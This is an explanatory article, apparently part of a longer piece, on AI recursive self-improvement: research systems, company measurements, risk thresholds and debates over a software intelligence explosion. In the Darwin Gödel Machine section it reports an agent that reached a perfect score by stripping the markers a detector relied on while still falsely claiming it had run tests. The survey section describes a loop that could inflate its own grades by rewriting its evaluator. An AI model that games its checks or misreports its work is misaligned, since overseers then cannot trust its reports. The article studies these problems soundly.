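|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to carry out an upgrade that people designed | Writes the practice problems that an engineer asked for |
| 2 | Which weakness to fix, and how | Notices from its test results that it misreads probabilities, and picks a remedy |
| 3 | What to learn next | Plans a course of study that puts statistics before economics |
| 4 | How to adapt after release | Retrains itself on mistakes that users have corrected |
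| 5 | How the improvement process works | Replaces its training method with one it invented |

Level 4 is close to continual learning, which other roadmaps either put before self-improvement or leave out. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, self-improvement appeals to the researchers partly because it might limit the rising cost of developing new models.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put about 370 (75.4%) at levels 1 and 2, about 92 at levels 3 and 4, and about 29 (5.9%) at level 5. These figures describe what researchers are working on, not what they have achieved. For example, a small program that rewrites its own search method could belong at level 5 even if it hardly improves, but it would matter far less than a level 1 system that halved a company's training costs.

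A high level is compatible with human control. Even at level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, decide how many chips the AI can use and veto a release. The researchers consider programming the clearest route to higher levels because software tests give immediate feedback, whereas experiments in robotics or medicine are slow and expensive.

### What improves and who checks it

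The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, by Mingguang Chen, Licheng Wang and Bo Qu, sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the AI improves.

| What the AI improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | An agent saves a procedure that worked | 393 |
| Its weights, through training | STaR learns from its own correct reasoning | 340 |
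| The evaluator that judges its work | A model learns to grade proofs more accurately | 318 |
| AI research itself | An agent proposes and tests a new training method | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The survey also classifies loops by how closed they are. In the most open loops, a person reviews every change. In a partly closed loop, an automatic check determines which changes are kept, but people audit the results and decide what to release. In a fully closed loop, the AI makes, checks and applies its changes without human review. Most of the papers describe partly closed loops. The July survey describes the rarest combination, a fully closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, as the most consequential for safety.

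For example, a model might write essays, grade them and train on the ones with the highest grades. If it could also change the grading, it could raise its grades by grading more generously, and nothing inside the loop would distinguish that from better writing. The survey ranks evaluators by dependability, from programs that check formal proofs down to a model's opinion of its own work, and finds that the strongest demonstrated improvement comes with the most dependable checks. Models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail and sometimes make it worse. Researchers have responded by returning to external checks, so this part of the field has become less autonomous and more reliable.

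The survey gives only a rough picture. It sorted papers largely by keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections. Nearly three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, so it is too early to know which will last. The survey also covers only what companies choose to publish, so it probably misses the most advanced work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which instead tests changes and records the results.

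The process starts with one coding agent. In each round, a selection program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of tasks it failed, then proposes and codes a change to its own scaffolding. The new version then attempts problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports in which automatic tests check each repair. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later one can use.

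After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems, compared with 20% for the first. The changes were practical, such as reading part of a file instead of the whole file, or writing several repairs and choosing the best. Luck can explain only a little of the gain. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20% and attempted 200 problems, the best score would typically be about 27%.

People designed the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't alter any of them. The language model's weights also stayed fixed. Yudkowsky's objection to Engelbart's team therefore applies here too, since the tools improved but the part that designed the improvements did not. Some feedback is still possible, because new scaffolding can make a fixed model better at programming, and editing scaffolding is programming.

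One side experiment showed why it matters who controls the check. The researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, but the false claims continued.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, improves programs other than itself. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each new version. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, stores it with its score, and gives Gemini a selection of good and varied programs to use in proposing the next edit. This can continue for thousands of edits without a person reading any of them, but the whole process depends on the human-written evaluator.

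Some of these programs help Google build AI. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also found a better way to split up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened overall training time by 1%. The small overall gain implies that the operation took about a twentieth of the training time.

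Here the model did help to train its successor, but its help would shorten a 100-day run by only one day. One saving isn't enough to tell whether the next Gemini will find bigger ones. Savings of this kind also run out, because speeding up an operation that takes a twentieth of the time can't save more than that twentieth.

### Has the improver improved?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% shows that the final agent fixes bugs better than the first, but not whether it is also better at improving agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" that could settle this. Researchers give an early improver and a late one the same starting agent and budget, then compare the agents they produce.

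Suppose the early improver raises the starting agent's score from 20% to 30%. If the late improver raises the same agent's score to 40%, it has become better at making improvements. If the late improver also raises the score to 30%, the earlier rise came from gains that added up while skill at making improvements stayed constant. To show that self-improvement is accelerating, researchers would have to repeat the test over many rounds and find that the late improver's advantage keeps growing.

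Zhang's team compared its self-modifying system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. The self-modifying system did better, which is evidence that self-modification helps over a whole run. But the agents being modified also differed between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't meet the stricter standard of isolating the improver's skill.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used to choose between versions. Just 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs, so most of the reported results could come from one lucky run. Of the 26 studies that claimed a system had become better at making improvements, 23 reported a relevant comparison, but only four used the same starting point and budget.

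In some of the systems, the loop appeared to work when it didn't. In one, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while their accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never managed the task they were for. Most of the 90 systems may well have improved in the way their creators believe, but the published experiments don't test the claim that the improvement is recursive. Most researchers could run that test with the systems they already have.

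### What Anthropic measured

AI companies can measure how AI affects the development of frontier models, which these small systems can't show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how engineers' responsibilities grow with experience. Junior engineers carry out tasks specified by others, more experienced ones work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which goals are worth pursuing. According to the essay, Anthropic's model Claude can do much of the work at the first two stages but is still far behind people at choosing goals.

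In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code.

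The later lines of code are probably worth less than the earlier ones. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company did not save four years of work it needed. If the value of code rose with the cube root of its quantity, eight times the code would be worth only twice as much. Thomas Kwa of METR gets a similar number using a different method. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, he argues that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

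Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had become about as good as their own. Outside the company, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes by recent agents, even though those fixes pass SWE-bench's tests. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line. Anthropic has added an automatic reviewer that would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, but the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

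Its other evidence comes closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The test is much like the training example at the start of the roadmap. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

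The 52-fold speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contained. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from code that a company uses every day, so the result does not mean that Anthropic could train its frontier models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code. It shows that models have improved greatly at reaching a fixed goal with a dependable check, and AlphaEvolve also does well under these conditions.

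### Experiments and judgement

In another project, Claude agents chose their own experiments. People gave them an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one without losing much of its ability. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

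Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's best score, which is its score after training on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model's best was 80%, the humans' result would be a score of 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers worked for about a week, perhaps 80 hours between them, while the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. That is only $22.50 per agent-hour, which a company might gladly pay. The more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Also, although the agents designed every experiment, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method beforehand.

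Anthropic's most direct test of research judgement used 129 moments from its staff's open-ended investigations, all from sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. Each model was given the session up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

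The researchers had gone wrong in all 129 cases, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, a model with those success rates would win most comparisons only if researchers chose poorly more than about two-thirds of the time. Most real decisions probably fall between the two, and the experiment can't show how the model would do on those.

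The samples are also small, so each of the two main percentages has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The judge also came from the same family of models as the competitors. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore moderately good evidence of improvement. The 20% result is a clear sign that letting the model make every such choice would have made the research worse.

Anthropic argues that this weakness may not prevent acceleration. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. If people only had to set the direction, which is a small part of the work, each could direct much more research. That is plausible, but the quality of human direction would then matter more, because a poor choice of problem would waste the work of many agents instead of one person.

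### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, said the company had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI based this judgement on its own metrics.

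By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is almost 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. In May, agents were still running for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

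The ratio of 3.1 gives an hour in which an agent repeats a failed approach the same weight as one in which it finds a serious bug, and several agents may work on the same problem, so it doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

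Success at tasks is more informative. From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose at each level of difficulty, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. These tasks are also shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's definition of an intern. Needing help is compatible with that definition, since an intern works under direction, but it limits how many agents one person can supervise.

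There are signs that AI gives researchers useful help. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The number of posts in a main channel for technical questions also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that researchers were asking people elsewhere.

OpenAI tracked what agents were doing by sorting the text they produced into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The amount of text in every phase grew between January and August, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This measure undercounts planning, because a decision to abandon a project might take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also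 states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which matches Anthropic's account of the work people still do.

The automated researcher is a much more demanding goal than the intern, and it is due only 18 months later. OpenAI describes it as a system that can advance deep learning and AI alignment under human supervision. The intern can succeed by doing tasks that people have defined well, but the researcher has to turn vague questions into such tasks. Under this definition, people could still choose the questions, so OpenAI could reach its goal in 2028 without completely automating its research.

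### From more work to faster progress

Running time, the amount of code and the number of experiments measure activity. A company could increase all three without making faster progress, for example if the extra experiments taught it little.

METR tried to measure progress itself in the assessment of Anthropic that the AI Futures forecasters used in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

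The estimate depends on how the analyst handles the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

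METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but its estimate that AI caused about 80% of it is tentative. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right and applies on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution depends heavily on the total acceleration.

| Total acceleration | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|
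| 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2.9-fold | 2.3-fold |

Measures of activity show much larger gains than these numbers. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code, and the median estimate among 130 research staff polled in March was that AI let them produce four times as much work. The company's models improved about twice as fast, and not all of that was due to AI. The figures cover slightly different periods, but it makes sense that the gains are smaller in measures closer to research progress, because additional code adds less and less value and more productive people still have to wait for experiments.

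Even the twofold figure covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers. It may be weak evidence of whether the models improved faster at open-ended judgement, where they fell short in Anthropic's own tests.

METR also had to rely on a company with a large financial interest in the conclusion. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that the report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He says Anthropic commissioned the report and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the report and interviewed about 15 employees, which is much better access than outsiders usually get. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published version had several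 plausible interpretations, so other researchers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

### When automation becomes a risk

The leading companies have each defined a point at which automated research would call for stronger precautions. The Rundown AI compares the policies.

| Company | Threshold | Response or concern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fully automated AI research. One sign is sustained progress between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt further development until the company has defined adequate safeguards |
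| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or research automation that sharply accelerates development | Security research and thorough records of how the company uses AI in development |
| Google DeepMind | AI that could fully automate a team working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Stronger successors could appear faster than defences against them |

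The same model could meet one of these thresholds but not another. If AI could do all of a research team's work but a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace, it might reach Google DeepMind's threshold without showing OpenAI's sign of acceleration. The reverse could happen if researchers with excellent AI tools made progress five times as fast. Because of the conditions about cost, a model that is too expensive to replace a team today could also reach a threshold later only because prices fell.

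METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's own threshold uses the less definite word "sharply", and the company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusions. It criticised the company's use of a small staff survey and said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

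A similar disagreement followed Anthropic's next report, in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

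METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty in the benchmark measure alone ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the company was above or below a factor of two.

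## Whether self-improvement would be fast or slow, the argument of 2025 and 2026

METR's best guess in October 2026 was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That could be the start of a runaway loop, or close to the most a laboratory can gain before something other than labour limits it. Since early 2025, researchers have argued mainly about a "software intelligence explosion", in which automated research makes AI software improve faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. New chips take years to design and build, so an explosion that didn't need them could be much more sudden.

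### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI that can do any remote job at an AI company. The company could run many times more AI researchers than it has people, so progress would jump at first. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to more than double software efficiency (r > 1).

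They look for r in the history of several kinds of software. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published on the subject. If cumulative effort doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 12.6/9 = 1.4, which is Epoch's central estimate.

| Kind of software | Estimate of r |
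|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

None of these is a language model, although Eth and Davidson mention preliminary work at Epoch that put r for language models at least as high as for image recognition. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a program needs, not how much computing power. The last row divides a 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson are suspicious of the result.

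They then adjust the estimates. Better fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they halve to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the automated researchers in this scenario would not. These adjustments are judgements, and the halving alone would take the image-recognition figure from 1.4 to 0.7, below the threshold. Eth and Davidson give an explosion a 30% to 60% chance if the supply of chips stayed fixed and nobody chose to slow down.

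### How large and how long

The table applies the feedback equation, with λ = 1, to a company where automation has already cut the doubling time of software efficiency to one month.

| r | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 months | 8,300 years |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 33 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 17 months |
| 1.4 | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 months |

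A low r doesn't rule out one very fast year. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling of software takes three days. Software then progresses as much in the first year as it would in about five years at the recent rate. The second year brings a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third brings one year. A government would have to deal with the first year's progress whether or not an explosion followed.

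In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion more strictly, as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. He gives this a 10% to 40% chance. The odds are lower than in his paper with Eth partly because the event is more extreme.

A gain that large also requires software to have that much room to improve. Like Greenblatt, Eth and Davidson use human learning as a yardstick. They estimate that matching its efficiency would have made the largest training runs of early 2025 about 100 times more efficient, a gain of 6.6 doublings. A 100,000-fold gain takes 16.6 doublings. They see no reason for human learning to be the limit, but they have no working example of more efficient learning.

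Later attempts to put numbers on the explosion have the same weakness. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest argument for a slow loop comes from computer design. If a share p of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

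1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day research project 50 times as fast, that part shrinks to 1.6 days, but the other 20 days remain. The project takes 21.6 days, so it runs 4.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up 95 days' worth by the same factor, the project takes 6.9 days and runs 14.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise these speedups only to 5 and 20 times.

Once AI is this fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speed-up. In the 80% case, doubling the AI's speed again raises the overall speed-up from 4.6 to 4.8. Halving the time that the other work takes would instead raise it to 8.6.

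Anthropic ran into this when its engineers began to produce much more code and human review became the bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend 80 hours writing code for every 20 hours that colleagues spent reviewing it. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the same code takes 10 hours to write and 20 to review. Output per hour rises 3.3-fold, and review now makes up two-thirds of the total time. Similarly, Anthropic's staff now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

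People who expect a fast loop can reply that p isn't fixed. A company has a strong incentive to automate whatever is slowing it down, and Anthropic already has an automatic code reviewer. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, AI does all the work, so no human step is left to cause delays, though experiments would still need chips. But a company can safely hand over checking only if the AI checks well. In Epoch AI's trial on its own work, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that checking may be one of the last steps to be automated.

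### Whether researchers can replace chips

A team with too few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, and a team with plenty can try everything. How far this trade can go is the central question in the dispute. Economists describe it with the formula for experiments in the AI Futures Model, here with computing power (K) and labour (L) weighted equally:

research output = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

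Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1. Whenever ρ is below zero and K stays fixed, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. If K and L both start at 1, the ceiling is (½)^(1/ρ).

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue against the fast loop. They cited a study of American manufacturing whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, unlimited labour could speed it up only about sixfold, and that pace would fall as ideas became harder to find.

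| ρ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 7 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 316 | None |

Davidson thinks the most likely range is −0.2 to 0, and the AI Futures forecasters chose about −0.15. In Forethought's note he argues that economists' estimates from factories are a poor guide, because they are usually based on small changes, such as a doubling of labour relative to machinery, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also count extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

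He also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. Researchers with unlimited time to think could remove bugs before running anything, stop bad experiments early and test ideas on small models, a cheap kind of experiment that has no equivalent for a maker of washing machines. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

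A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the LessWrong version of Davidson's note, applied the formula to the reverse case, in which labour stays fixed and computing power grows. The commenter imagined today's AI companies with the same staff, but with one man and an abacus in place of their chips. By the formula, switching to modern chips would make their research only about four times as fast, which is absurd. The example shows that the formula can fail badly over long ranges, but not how it fails when labour grows and chips don't. There is little historical evidence on that case. By the commenter's estimate, computing power for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labour by only three or four.

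### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power can substitute for researchers at AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If companies respond by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

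The elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, adding one without the other has limited effect. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. At that value, a company would use six times as much computing per researcher if the price of computing halved relative to wages, and 1,000 times the labour would make research about 330 times as fast.

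Their second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. The models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

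The same data therefore support both sides, depending on how large an experiment has to be. The consequences can hardly be more different:

| Relation between labour and chips | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | r multiplied by labour's share above 1 |
| Each needs the other (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

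Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. In the middle case, the result depends on labour's share of the contribution to research. If that share is a half, r has to exceed 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts computing power's share at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective r to a third of its original value and takes it below 1. The same cut would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1–4 into 0.3–1.3, so an explosion would still be possible at the top.

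Davidson questioned the idea that experiments must be large. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is a reasonable point, but the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the loss. The fall in large experiments also reveals a weakness in the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

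The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes an experiment in which an AI company gives its research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compares their progress. If teams with a tenth of the chips found improvements nearly as good, the case for fast self-improvement would be much stronger.

### Training time and recursive criticality

Long training runs, which the feedback equation leaves out, would also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If efficiency rose 30-fold, the company could make the next run a third as long and still train with ten times the effective compute.

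If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 0.75 times as long as the one before, an endless series of runs fits into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. If each run takes 0.9 times as long, the series takes 20 months. Davidson estimated from a simple model that retraining would make the step from automated research to superhuman AI up to three times as long. Retraining delays an intelligence explosion in these examples but doesn't prevent one, though any gain used to shorten runs can't also be used to increase capability.

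Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay with the other frictions. The model resembles the theory of epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Here the question is whether an improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next cycle of development:

R = χ·a / σ

The gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI capability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of that gain left after review, testing and integration into the next model. The hardness, σ, is how quickly further progress gets more difficult, and is unrelated to the elasticity also written as σ. If R is above 1, improvements amplify one another. In the simple feedback equation, where AI does all the research and every gain takes effect at once, R equals r.

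For example, if a is 0.6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, then R is 1.5. If a backlog of unreviewed work reduces χ to 0.3, R falls to 0.9 and the loop dies out, although the AI is just as capable. Checking results can therefore determine whether the loop runs away, as well as how fast it runs.

The delay between cycles doesn't affect which side of the threshold a laboratory is on, but it limits the speed. At R = 1.5 with a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however many chips the company buys. Extra chips and staff speed up progress without changing R in the basic model, so rapid progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary growth for some time.

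Burtsev expects the loop to weaken as a research approach nears its limit. In the reference scenario, capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Hardness, defined as 2/(1 − capability), rises from 2 at the start to 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. A laboratory with a constant realised gain (χ·a) of 6 would have a self-amplifying loop when it reached AGI but would lose it at a capability of about 0.67, before superintelligence. It could still reach superintelligence, but more slowly, unless a new approach moved the limit. These milestone positions are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the quantities that would replace them.

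The model also applies to several companies at once. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined R is 1.1, so together they have a self-amplifying loop that neither has alone. This supports Hanson's old view that a whole community drives progress, though here the result could be an explosion with no single company in the lead.

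### Four routes past AGI

AI could still surpass human level if the software loop failed. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe recursive improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence. Developers could also scale up the systems that reached AGI, discover a new approach to AI, or combine many agents into a group more capable than any of its members. The routes can operate at the same time, and progress on one can help the others. A larger supply of chips, for instance, allows bigger models, larger groups of agents and more experiments.

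The frictions the paper describes would affect these routes differently. If investors stopped paying for more chips, the most direct effect would be on scaling. A shortage of good training data would also slow scaling, though AI might generate data by acting in simulations and the real world. Advanced models may need so much computing power that a company can run only a few of them, which would limit collectives. Genewein and colleagues leave open how strong these frictions will be, but they think the arrival of AGI is more likely to be a series of large changes than a single dramatic step.

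They also work out what would happen if the best models hardly improved. Better chips and algorithms would still reduce the cost of running an AI of fixed ability at least fourfold a year. Work that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even without an intelligence explosion, work that only the richest companies can now afford would become routine, which they call "cognitive industrialization".

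### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this as the possibility that AGI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to change how they work. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them.

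Even companies that expect rapid self-improvement accept part of this. Anthropic writes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. It expects such delays to set the pace of change for most people, even if its laboratory runs as fast as its chips allow. Its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, but the people who maintain the software couldn't repair them fast enough to keep up.

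This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI research. An AI company can adopt its own new model on the day it finishes training, because it has no regulator to satisfy and its staff are eager to use it. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to Claude in about 15 months. Slow adoption elsewhere would still affect AI companies, because those that can't sell AI widely will struggle to pay for more chips. But it would do little to stop a self-improvement loop that runs on the chips they already have.

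The argument also assumes that people will still be the ones putting AI to use. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, distinguishes an AI that works mainly through computers from one that runs factories and builds robots directly, which might avoid many of the usual delays. Conitzer notes that Anthropic's description of slow change doesn't fit the more extreme outcomes, and thinks hardly anyone has worked out which outcome to expect.

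Slow institutions can also be a problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments facing AI with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. If laws change that slowly while laboratories accelerate, the delay protects the public from sudden change in daily life but leaves the laboratories largely unregulated when regulation matters most.

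### Slowing down on purpose

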